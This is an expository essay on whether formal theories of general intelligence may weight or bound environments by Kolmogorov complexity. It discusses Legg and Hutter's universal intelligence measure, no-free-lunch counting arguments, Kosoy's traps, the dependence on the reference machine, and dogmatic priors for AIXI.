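# Is it justified to assume simple environments in a theory of general intelligence?

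## What it means to bound the complexity of an environment

A theory of general intelligence is an attempt to say what it takes to be good at many different tasks. The usual approach is to describe an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions, and a range of *environments* in which it might act. The better the agent does across the range, the more intelligent it is. The best-known formal account of this kind is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses a long list of psychologists' definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

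Most of the difficulty lies in the phrase "wide range". Formal accounts mostly exclude environments that require very long descriptions, or give them almost no weight. Debating whether this is justified first requires some definitions.

### Agents, environments and regret

An environment is whatever receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The two take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going, and the agent responding with an action. The record of everything exchanged so far is the *history*. Mathematically, the environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward for every history. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives its next action for every history. Neither definition depends on how the rule is carried out, so a policy can be a computer program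 or a person pressing keys.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A right guess wins both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player then observes how the coins landed. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The policy "always guess 1" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy does better.

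Now suppose the coins are bent, so that each lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up 81% of the time and exactly one head 18%. "Always guess 1" now earns an average of 18 cents a round, while "always guess 2" would earn 81. The difference of 63 cents is its *regret* per round, where regret is how much worse a learner does than a chosen competitor in the same environment. A policy that guesses 1 for twenty rounds, notices the run of heads and switches permanently to 2 has a total expected regret of $12.60, however many rounds follow. A policy that never switches has an expected regret of $630 after a thousand rounds.

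A learner's regret depends on which competitor it is compared with. Even the best guesser earns 19 cents less per round than a clairvoyant who knew every toss in advance. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) do not consider this a failing. They think a learner should do about as well as any method it could actually have used, which rules out clairvoyance.

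### Measuring complexity

The standard measure of complexity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string x of zeros and ones, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, called the *reference machine*. Different machines give different lengths, and how much that matters is disputed. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K because a short program can print it using a loop and a counter.

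Low complexity can be hard to spot. In the first ten billion decimal digits of π, each digit appears about equally often, as if the digits had been drawn at random. A code based on those frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits to transmit the digits, even if it groups them into long blocks. But as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out, the sender could instead transmit a one-line formula for π, and the receiver's computer could calculate the digits from it.

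No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K exceeds a billion bits. This longer program would contain only the number one billion and some fixed code, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. But by the definition of K, no program that short can print that string. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) presents this argument as a version of Berry's paradox, about the smallest number that no short phrase can define. Any theory built on K therefore defines complexity as a quantity that we can only approximate in practice.

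What mathematicians can do is count. The proof in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) takes a few lines. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than c bits takes a program of fewer than n − c bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so the fraction of strings of a given length that have a program more than c bits shorter than themselves is below 2^(−c). For c = 10, that is less than one in 1,024. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, for example, but only 1,023 programs shorter than ten bits. The same bound holds for strings of any length, so the shortest description of almost every string is within a few bits of the string's own length.

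In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) define the complexity of an environment as the length of the shortest program that computes its probability rule. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits, and some of them compute nothing useful or the same rule as another, so fewer than 2^(k+1) environments have complexity of at most k bits. For k = 20, there are at most about two million such environments.

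Even a large k can exclude almost all environments of a given kind. For example, an environment might only mark an agent's answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions against a fixed answer key. There are 2^1000 possible keys, and each makes a different environment. A limit of 900 bits admits fewer than 2^901 environments in total, so fewer than 1 in 2^99 of the answer keys fall within it.

### The rule and the history

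The complexity of an environment can mean the complexity of the probability rule that defines it or of a particular history it produces. People often conflate the two.

A fair coin is about as simple as an environment can be, but its long histories can rarely be compressed much. One line of code can compute its rule, which is that each toss has a 50% chance of landing heads, whatever came before. All 2^1000 sequences of a thousand tosses are equally likely, so by the counting argument there is a better than 99.9% chance that the sequence that comes up can't be compressed by more than ten bits. The coin is still a computable environment in Legg and Hutter's sense, because a program can easily compute the probabilities, even though no program can print a typical endless sequence of tosses.

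The reverse mistake is to treat a regular history as proof of a simple rule. A fair coin can alternate between heads and tails for a thousand tosses, and that sequence is exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of the same length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* uses a similar pair of strings, one patterned and one patternless, to show why probability cannot distinguish them when both come from the same coin, whereas description length can.

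A complex environment could follow a fixed, infinite table of zeros and ones with no pattern. It outputs one entry per round and returns to the first entry whenever someone restarts it, so it is deterministic. But describing its rule requires listing the table, and the first million entries alone take about a million bits. No finite program can produce the whole table, so the environment is not computable. If every entry after the first million were zero, the environment would be computable, with a K of roughly a million.

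Someone who watches a thousand rounds cannot tell the coin from the table. A restart would distinguish them, because only the table repeats its sequence. They also differ in regret. Suppose each correct guess of the next symbol earns 1 point. Against the coin, every guesser averages half a point a round and no policy can do better, so expected regret is zero. Against the table, a policy that contains a copy of the table scores every round. A learner without the copy falls behind that policy by an average of half a point a round for as long as the patternless part lasts.

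So noise in the data is not evidence of a complex environment. Anyone who argues from the messiness of the world has to specify whether the rule itself is messy or only its output, because a limit on K applies to the rule.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter combine these pieces in a single formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the policy and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit of K(μ). The result, Υ, is the policy's *universal intelligence*. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1.

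The cap on total reward keeps an endless sum of rewards finite without building a preferred planning horizon into the measure. The usual method is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about twenty rounds ahead, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess. Under the cap, rewards can be spread over time differently in each environment.

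A toy example with only three environments shows how the weights work. Each environment has a keypad of the ten digits, and their complexities are 3, 5 and 10 bits (invented figures, and far too low for real programs). The first two run for twenty rounds each. The first gives the agent 0.05 points whenever it presses an odd digit, and the second gives it 0.05 points whenever it switches between odd and even. In the third, the agent enters three digits and gets a third of a point for each one that matches a fixed, patternless code.

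Two agents take the test. The learner starts out knowing nothing. It loses a few rounds to trial and error in each of the first two environments and is still guessing in the third. The specialist enters the correct code in every environment and then presses keys at random.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd digits pay | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
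| Switching pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The code pays | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.138 | 0.079 |

The learner's weighted score is clearly higher than the specialist's. With equal weights, the specialist would win, averaging 0.67 to the learner's 0.60. The specialist does better only in the third environment, where a perfect result adds less than a thousandth of a point to the weighted score.

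Legg and Hutter intended this behaviour. Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one fairly complex environment but fails to exploit even simple patterns elsewhere. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, achieves the highest possible Υ, but no computer can run it because it relies on K.

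### Legg and Hutter's reasons

Legg and Hutter admit every computable environment because they regard flexibility as the mark of intelligence and so want the range to be as broad as possible. If someone changed the rules of chess, for example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. They give two reasons for not going further and admitting every possible probability rule. First, there are uncountably many such rules, more than there are finite descriptions, so some of them have no program and nobody could test an agent in them with a computer. Second, most of them would be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn from.

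The remaining environments have no upper limit on their complexity, and some behave randomly. Legg and Hutter know of no physical law that falls outside this set, and they conclude that it is the largest reasonable one. But their remark about structure is already an argument against complexity. They exclude the infinite patternless table because there is nothing in it to learn, yet they keep the table with a million entries, where there is just as little to learn for the first million rounds.

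The set of environments E is infinite, so its members cannot all have equal weight, but this alone does not require giving simple environments more. Legg and Hutter argue for that by considering an agent that has seen a few observations and does not know which environment it is in. Many hypotheses fit what it has seen, and the most common way to choose among them is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. If using the razor well is part of being intelligent, a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents for using it, and it will do so if simple environments weigh more. The weight halves with each additional bit of an environment's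 program because each bit has two possible values.

Legg and Hutter say "on average" because the razor can fail. In another of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note only by saying Yes. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says Yes without much thought, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says Yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say No and survive. Legg and Hutter argue that Yes was still the intelligent answer. Their weighting supports this, at least on any ordinary reference machine, because a program for the game with the shooting needs an extra clause about round thirteen, so it is longer than a program for the plain game and gets less weight.

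They distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment can have a very intricate rule and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but as easy as possible. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment, not to ways of scoring well in it.

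The step from Occam's razor to the weights is weaker than the rest of the argument. The razor is advice for an agent that does not know which environment it is in, while the weights are an examiner's decision about which environments should count. The two coincide if agents meet environments with those probabilities, or if using the razor is part of what "intelligent" means. Legg and Hutter rely on the second idea, mostly because people generally consider the razor rational and IQ tests are marked accordingly. That is decent evidence about how people use the word, but not much evidence about environments, and it leaves open whether a measure of this kind favours simple environments too heavily.

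### Forms that a restriction can take

Complexity weighting is only one way to restrict the range of environments.

The bluntest restriction is a *complexity bound*, which admits only environments with K at most some number k. In the toy example, a bound of 5 bits would remove the environment with the code, and with it everything the specialist is good at. Theorists can also place such a bound on the agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a write-up from a 2024 research camp, proposes a maximum description length for policies, to rule out giant look-up tables that list an action for every possible sequence of observations. For environments, it suggests a diverse class weighted by something like description length. If all the environments were mazes without loops, for example, the policy "stay against the left wall" would solve every one, but nobody would call it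 an agent in any interesting sense.

*Complexity weighting* excludes no environment, but its effect is close to that of a bound. The weights add up to no more than 1, so for any margin there is some k such that the infinitely many environments above k cannot together change any agent's score by more than that margin. For a margin of 0.001, for example, an agent could fail in every environment above the corresponding k and still come that close to the maximum score.

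Another option is a *limit on computing time*. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Υ into a test that a computer can run. They generated random programs in a language with only a few symbols, used each program as an environment, and discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps of computation in a single round. About 90% stayed within the limit. Their motive was practical, since no procedure can always distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is slow. There is also a theoretical motive, since Legg and Hutter note that people would hardly call an environment simple if its program was very short but took an enormous time to run. They mention measures of complexity that take both length and running time into account. These can differ widely, as the table with a million entries has a long description but takes almost no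 time to read out, and a program of a few lines can run for centuries before it produces the next observation.

Finally, a theorist can impose a *structural condition* that doesn't depend on description length. The most important example is the absence of *traps*, which are actions that permanently lose a substantial share of long-term value, such as saying Yes in the thirteenth round. Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) classifies environments by structure and identifies classes in which a general agent can learn to behave optimally. One is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action, and the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Such an environment may still take a million bits to describe, and the game with the gun has a fatal trap even though it takes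 very few.

The universal intelligence measure requires computable rules and a cap on total reward, and it weights environments by complexity, but it sets no time limit and allows traps. Each of these choices needs its own defence, since an argument for ignoring long descriptions doesn't justify ignoring traps or slow programs. Ebtekar and colleagues hold that any method that makes useful predictions must start with some bias that didn't come from its data. If they are right, a theory of general intelligence must make some restriction, but it remains open which of these, if any, it may assume.

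## Why some restriction on environments seems unavoidable

Two arguments suggest that a theory of general intelligence has to restrict the environments it considers. The older one is about prediction and goes back to David Hume's problem of induction. Past observations are logically compatible with any future, so a learner has to favour some continuations over others before it has seen any data. The other argument is about mistakes that an agent can't undo.

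### The counting argument

No-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version using only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs, each with one of k possible labels. A problem is a function that assigns a label to every input, so there are k^n problems. The learner sees the labels of m inputs and has to predict the label of another.

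Such a function is a list of n labels, one for each input. The observations fix m entries and leave the other n − m free, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Choosing a label for any unseen input fixes one more entry and leaves k^(n−m−1) functions. This number is the same for every label, so the functions that fit the data divide evenly among all k labels.

In their example, the inputs and labels are both the numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner must predict f(0) after seeing that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The other 16 values are unknown, so 19^16 functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the data. Each of the 19 possible answers is given by exactly 19^15 of these functions, or about 15 quintillion. Most people would say 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits, and it gives f(0) = 9.

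Ebtekar and colleagues argue that preferring small families of functions does not by itself favor straight lines over the cubic. Statisticians advise choosing from a small family because a good fit from a large one may be luck. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less on these 19 numbers but only 361 straight lines, so a line that passes through all three points seems more trustworthy. But the cubic belongs to small families too. If we fix its first two terms, x³ − 4x², and let the rest vary, the resulting family also has 361 members. This family looks rigged only to someone who already finds straight lines more natural. Straight lines do as badly when the true function is the cubic as this family does when the true function is f(x) = x.

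Testing on fresh data doesn't help either. Suppose the learner picks functions at random from those that fit, checks each against two inputs it held back, and discards the failures. About one in 361 passes. But the functions that pass are still split evenly among the 19 labels at each of the remaining 14 inputs, so the function the learner finds fits five points and does no better than guessing on the rest.

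The remaining functions all fit the data equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. If a learner still does better than one in 19 on unseen inputs, and not by luck, it must have preferred some of those functions, and that preference, called its *inductive bias*, must have suited the problem. A learner with the same bias will do worse than chance on other problems, because the average over all problems is fixed. So any theory in which a learner succeeds generally must include an assumption about which problems the learner will meet.

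### Learning the bias from experience

Finding out which rules tend to work is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies even if people prefer f(x) = x because rules like it have worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating each whole function as a single label, and they cite recent work by David Wolpert on the same point.

With 19 inputs and 19 labels there are 19^19 functions, about two septillion. Suppose a learner has faced a thousand problems, discovered the complete function in each, and found that it was f(x) = x every time. Among all the sequences of problems that begin this way, each of the 19^19 functions comes next equally often. The thousand successes are therefore no better evidence that the next function will be f(x) = x than the three observations were that f(0) = 0.

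Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it started from microbes that knew very little and produced animals that learn well. Ebtekar and colleagues test this with a toy population. Each creature computes one fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. The population is infinite, so it has plenty of variety without mutations. Each day, the creatures receive one input x, and only those that output x survive. On the first three days, the inputs are 4, 8 and 11.

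If the population starts out evenly spread over all functions, one creature in 19 survives each day. Those alive after the third day have passed every test, but they are the same 19^16 functions as before. When the input 0 arrives on the fourth day, only one in 19 of them outputs 0, so three days of selection have not improved the survival rate.

A different starting population changes the result. Suppose, for illustration, that one creature in a thousand computes f(x) = x and the rest are evenly spread. Nearly all the others die in the first three days, so 87% of the survivors compute f(x) = x, and 88% of those survivors live through the fourth day. Now suppose that the one in a thousand computes the cubic instead. These creatures also make up 87% of the survivors after three days, but they all die on the fourth because the cubic agrees with f(x) = x only at 4, 8 and 11. The survival rate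 that day is 0.7%, much worse than the 5.3% for a population with no bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution began with a helpful bias toward functions that a small circuit can compute. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so such functions would have been common from the start. If so, selection amplified a bias that was already present in the chemistry.

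### A version for intelligence measures

Predicting labels is much simpler than acting in an environment, but the result applies to both. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) asked what would happen to a measure like Legg and Hutter's if environments had equal weights, drawing on a theorem that Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation algorithms in 1997.

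Hibbard's environments are finite-state machines. Each has a fixed number of states and a table that lists the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. All machines with the same number of states get equal weight, and he assumes that no machine ever revisits a state. Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a chess grandmaster and someone pressing keys at random both score 0.5.

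The proof pairs machines. If one machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent presses the left button in a certain state, another has the same table except that it gives 0 for that press. Neither machine can have been in that state earlier, so the agent's experience is identical in both until it presses the button, and it cannot tell which one it faces. The same is true of every state and every button, so at each step all rewards are equally likely, whatever the agent does.

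The assumption that states never recur is essential. A machine with a hundred states that runs for a million steps must revisit some of them. An agent that keeps pressing one button will be in a cycle within a hundred steps, and it can measure the cycle's reward and try another button if the reward is low. This lets it beat the average even if someone filled in the machine's table at random.

Hibbard defends the assumption by appealing to the second law of thermodynamics, which he thinks prevents the physical universe from ever repeating a state exactly. He notes that people can still predict things because they recognise new situations as similar to old ones. In the shorter 2009 version of the paper, he concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He sees this as the idea behind weighting by Kolmogorov complexity, since agents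 can learn an environment's behaviour more easily when its program is short.

### Whether the even average is reasonable

These theorems average evenly over all problems, which several critics think is a mistake. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that averaging evenly means assuming that the labels seen so far are no evidence about the rest. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption absurd for any real situation. They add that it would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts our experience.

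It's also unclear what "evenly" means. Suppose a machine prints twenty digits, each 0 or 1, and the first ten are all 1. If all sequences of twenty digits are equally probable, the next digit is 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the first ten were. But we could also treat every possible *number* of 1s, from none to twenty, as equally probable, and divide the probability of each number equally among the sequences with that many 1s. Then the first ten digits raise the probability that the next digit is 1 from 1/2 to 11/12.

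I think this objection succeeds against one common use of the theorems and fails against another.

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general-purpose learners are impossible and that engineers must design every algorithm for a particular domain. That conclusion depends on weighting all environments equally, which nobody has to accept. But the count behind the theorems involves no probabilities, so rejecting equal weights doesn't affect it, and anyone who rejects them must choose unequal weights instead. Unequal weights are an inductive bias, so the critics end up agreeing that a learner needs one.

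Lattimore and Hutter propose the weighting behind Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. They prove that if problems occur with probabilities given by these weights, some learner beats chance. Their learner sees the labels of all but a few inputs, and every label is 0 or 1. If all the labels it has seen are 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it guesses in a way that does no worse than chance. A program for "always 1" stays short however many inputs there are, but a program for "1 with a few exceptions" has to encode where the exceptions are, which takes more bits as the number of inputs grows. With enough inputs, "always 1" outweighs all the programs with exceptions combined, so the learner beats chance. The advantage may be tiny, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result extremely weak.

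They get a better bound for a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits. Its error rate is at most roughly twice the correct function's complexity divided by the number of labels it has seen. If the function takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner sees 100,000 labels chosen at random from a million, it will get at most about 2% of the others wrong. The sample must be random, or at least broad. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably settle on "always 0" and get all of the others wrong. As with AIXI, no computer can run this learner exactly.

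These results describe what happens if problems tend to be simple. Lattimore and Hutter support the claim that they do with intuitions like the one about the sky and with scientists' preference for a simple hypothesis over a look-up table that fits equally well. Rathmanner and Hutter also appeal to experience. All of this is a record of past problems, which is good evidence only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past. The count for sequences of problems shows that no such record can justify a bias from scratch.

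### Traps

The second argument for a restriction arises because an agent may not be able to recover from a mistake, whereas a learner that predicts the wrong label can usually do better next time.

One argument for restricting environments comes from the learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy first described in 2018 and updated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Kosoy wants a theory of intelligence to guarantee limits on an agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than an agent that knew the environment from the start. A set of environments is a *learnable class* if one policy approaches the best achievable result in every member as its time horizon grows. Kosoy argues that the set of all environments is not learnable, because some of them contain traps.

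Kosoy's example is a panel with two buttons, A and B. One sends the agent to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent can only learn which is which by pressing one. An agent that presses neither within a minute goes to hell. The two possible environments are X, where button A leads to heaven, and Y, where button B does.

Let heaven be worth 1 and hell 0, and suppose that a policy presses A with probability p. Its expected value is p in environment X and at most 1 − p in environment Y. An agent that knew which environment it was in would get 1 in either. The policy's regret is therefore 1 − p in X and at least p in Y. These add up to at least 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in at least one of the environments. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does more time, because there is only one choice. Therefore, no learnable class can contain both X and Y.

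The problem arises because the choice is permanent. If the agent could instead press a button every day for 10,000 days, and each press affected only that day, it could try A once and switch to B if the day went badly. It would lose at most one day in 10,000, so both environments could belong to the same learnable class.

A limit on complexity does not solve the problem. The programs for X and Y are both very short and differ only in which button they specify, so any reasonable limit admits both. Complexity weighting gives them nearly equal weights, and with exactly equal weights every policy loses half the available value on average. To get a guarantee, a theorist must exclude at least one of the environments. There is no reason to prefer either, so Kosoy suggests that symmetry would mean excluding both.

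Each environment is learnable by itself, however. The policy "press A" is optimal in X, so a class containing only X is learnable. The problem arises only when a class contains both environments. Whether there is a trap also depends on how one describes the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment, and every policy that presses a button in time has an expected value of 1/2. No policy can do better, so regret is zero and there is no trap. A bad outcome that nothing can prevent is not a trap either. The universe may be heading for a state in which life is impossible, but if all actions lead there, none of them adds regret by doing so.

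### Doing without guarantees

One critic of Kosoy's programme would keep both environments and drop the guarantee. An agent could start with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to environments before any data come in, and choose the action with the best expected result. AIXI works like this. On this view the two buttons are a hard choice under uncertainty. The agent should press A if it has some reason to think A is better, and if it has no reason to prefer either button, it has to guess. The critic thinks guarantees are the wrong tool for the most important decisions, such as those about nuclear deterrence, because nobody can learn to make them by trial and error.

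One of Kosoy's reasons for restricting environments is that even approximating the best action for a given prior seems feasible only for certain learnable classes, although Kosoy has no proof of this. Kosoy's main worry, though, is that an agent that takes the best action for its prior does well only on average over that prior, and may do terribly in the world it actually inhabits. For example, an agent that gives some credence to the idea that raising its left arm will send it to hell might never raise it, and so never find out that the idea is wrong. This hypothesis is fairly simple, so a prior that favours simplicity won't necessarily prevent the problem. Kosoy also wants to explain why intelligent creatures outcompete creatures that rely on instinct, and how evolution in a narrow range of habitats produced an intelligence that works well outside them. Both would be easier to understand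 if intelligence were effective in most environments rather than only on average.

The critic replies that if evolved animals have priors that suit the world, this is no coincidence, because evolution has tried a great many priors, including many simple ones. But the critic grants that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe. The toy population shows that evolution can't be the whole explanation. Selection made f(x) = x common only when enough creatures computed it to begin with, and it made the useless cubic common just as readily.

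Kosoy instead proposes assuming that the environment lets learners find out about each trap before they reach it. A weak learner such as evolution explores first and rarely meets a trap. What it learns allows a stronger learner, such as humanity, to explore further without much danger, and so on. The critic doubts that our world is like this, given that most species have gone extinct and that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought. Kosoy also admits that the assumption may amount to little more than saying that the prior is learnable. As it stands, the assumption provides no way to tell which environments have the property the theory needs.

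### What kind of bias is needed

The counting argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but it gives no reason to prefer one bias over another. In the toy population, we could replace f(x) = x with a patternless table of 19 randomly chosen outputs. If the daily tests follow this table, and one creature in a thousand computes it from the start, then 88% of the population survives the fourth day, as before. The creatures' bias works because it matches the tests, and the length of the table's description doesn't affect the calculation.

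Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that certain non-uniform distributions are symmetrical enough for every learner to do equally well on them. So whatever distribution replaces the uniform one must also make seen cases informative about unseen ones. A preference for short programs does this, but so does the assumption that a machine will return to its earlier states, even when the machine's table is random.

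Lattimore and Hutter's best argument for short programs is that they don't favour one kind of structure over another. A bias towards short programs helps with every problem that has a compact solution, while a bias towards a single table helps with only one. That is an advantage for a theory of *general* intelligence, provided that "short" means much the same in every programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it does, and prefer to measure length relative to a learner's *information vantage point*, meaning everything it can already draw on. The argument from traps doesn't support short programs, because the two buttons are as simple as an environment can be and still defeat every policy.

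## Whether simplicity belongs to the environment or to the language describing it

A program's length depends on the programming language. Some languages have a built-in command for a job that takes a page of code in others. So a limit on K restricts environments, and not just ways of describing them, only if the choice of reference machine matters little.

### The invariance theorem

The usual reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. Take two reference machines, A and B. Both are universal, so A can run any program for B once it has an *interpreter*, which is a program that translates B's instructions into A's. If the interpreter is c bits long, placing it in front of a program for B gives a program for A that is c bits longer and has the same output. So for every string or environment x,

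K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, perhaps with a different constant. The constants depend on the two machines but not on x, so switching between them changes K by at most a fixed number of bits.

With enough data, the choice of language hardly matters. A difference of 500 bits is only one two-millionth of a billion-bit file. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that prediction is similarly robust. The number of errors that Solomonoff induction makes on a deterministic computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's K, so a different machine raises the limit by only a constant. But if the limit is 500 errors and the learner makes only 400 predictions, the limit allows all of them to be wrong.

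The constant matters much more for a complexity bound. Suppose a theorist admits environments of at most 100 bits, and the interpreters between A and B are each 500 bits long, which is only about 60 characters of text. Machine B might have a patternless key of 400 yes-or-no answers built in. A test that scores an agent against this key could take 20 bits to describe on B but more than 400 on A, where the program has to spell out the key. B might also run ordinary programs only after a 500-bit password, so a simple game that takes 50 bits on A takes 550 on B. Of these two environments, the bound then admits only the game on A and only the test on B, and the two classes of admitted environments might not overlap at all.

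A generous limit is safer. If the limit is a million bits, every environment that A can describe in 999,500 bits is also within the limit on B. Only environments whose shortest programs are within 500 bits of the limit can be allowed on one machine and excluded on the other. Nearly all programs within the limit are that long, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, but any environment that a person would write by hand has a much shorter program.

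Complexity weighting has no such safe range, because most of the weight goes to the shortest programs. A shift of 500 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150.

### Natural and gruesome machines

The choice of machine can also reverse a prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence starting with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six. Solomonoff induction based on Python should therefore predict another zero. But on another universal machine, "ten zeros and then ones" could be a basic command, and "zeros forever" would need the longer program. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it has been observed and is green, or if it has not been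 observed and is blue. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but a language with a basic word for "grue" makes "all emeralds are grue" the shorter hypothesis.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the machines' predictions will converge with enough data, because each machine gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. They also answer the objection that nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these two replies don't work together, because different computable approximations do not always converge. Defenders can keep convergence only by accepting a method that no person or machine can use, since the predictions of a usable one may always depend on the choice of language.

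Even the first option would not work for a measure of intelligence. Convergence happens because a learner revises its weights as data come in. In the universal intelligence measure, an examiner sets the weights before the test and never revises them.

### Rigging the score

Hibbard shows how much power this gives the examiner. Pick any environment and build a machine with three rules:

- The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment.
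- A program that starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never halts.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever follows as an ordinary program.

This machine is universal because it can run every ordinary program after the zeros. The chosen environment has K = 1, so its weight is 1/2. All other environments have a combined weight of less than 2^(−n), so an agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment plus a remainder that the examiner can make as small as they like.

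In the earlier toy example, the learner scored 0.138 and the specialist who knew the code scored 0.079. If we apply this with n = 10 and choose the environment with the code, the other two environments each need 11 extra bits, so their complexities rise from 3 and 5 bits to 14 and 16. The specialist then scores 0.50 and the learner 0.05. Adding only 11 bits to each of those complexities reverses the ranking, even though the agents and environments are the same as before.

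Hibbard concludes that a measure of this kind needs a constraint on the machine. He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, without recursion and with a fixed amount of memory, so that each is a finite-state machine. He sets a maximum program length to keep the number of environments finite, and a minimum to prevent a few very short programs from dominating the score. He also wants actions and observations to be numbers and the language to include arithmetic. Short programs would then mostly respond to similar actions in similar ways, and agents could learn from those similarities.

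This would stop the rigging, but Hibbard says that building arithmetic into his language skews the environments towards the physical world. He thinks a measure's usefulness depends on how well its weights reflect that world.

### Agents that never explore

A bad choice of machine does more damage to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. For example, Kosoy's agent that is afraid to raise its left arm never finds out that doing so is safe.

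Leike and Hutter turn this into a theorem about AIXI, the agent that was supposed to be optimal. For any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", they define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, but never gives it another reward once it deviates. They then construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives this environment a large weight and all the usual environments a small one.

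Suppose the agent is 99% confident in the threat and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Disobeying is then worth at most about 0.01, since it can earn a reward only if the threat is false. If the left lever pays $1 on 2% of pulls and the right lever pays $1 on 90%, the agent will obey and pull the left lever forever. It will predict its poor results accurately, but they can't lower its confidence in the threat, because an agent that obeys sees the same results whether or not the threat is true.

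We might try to exclude dogmatic priors as too contrived by requiring short interpreters between the new machine and some reference machine, but even a strict limit would let in dogmas such as "always pull the left lever". Leike and Hutter calculate that an interpreter for running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about 7 bits for a threat of this strength. The interpreter for the other direction has to contain the policy and a few fixed pieces of code, so it is short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

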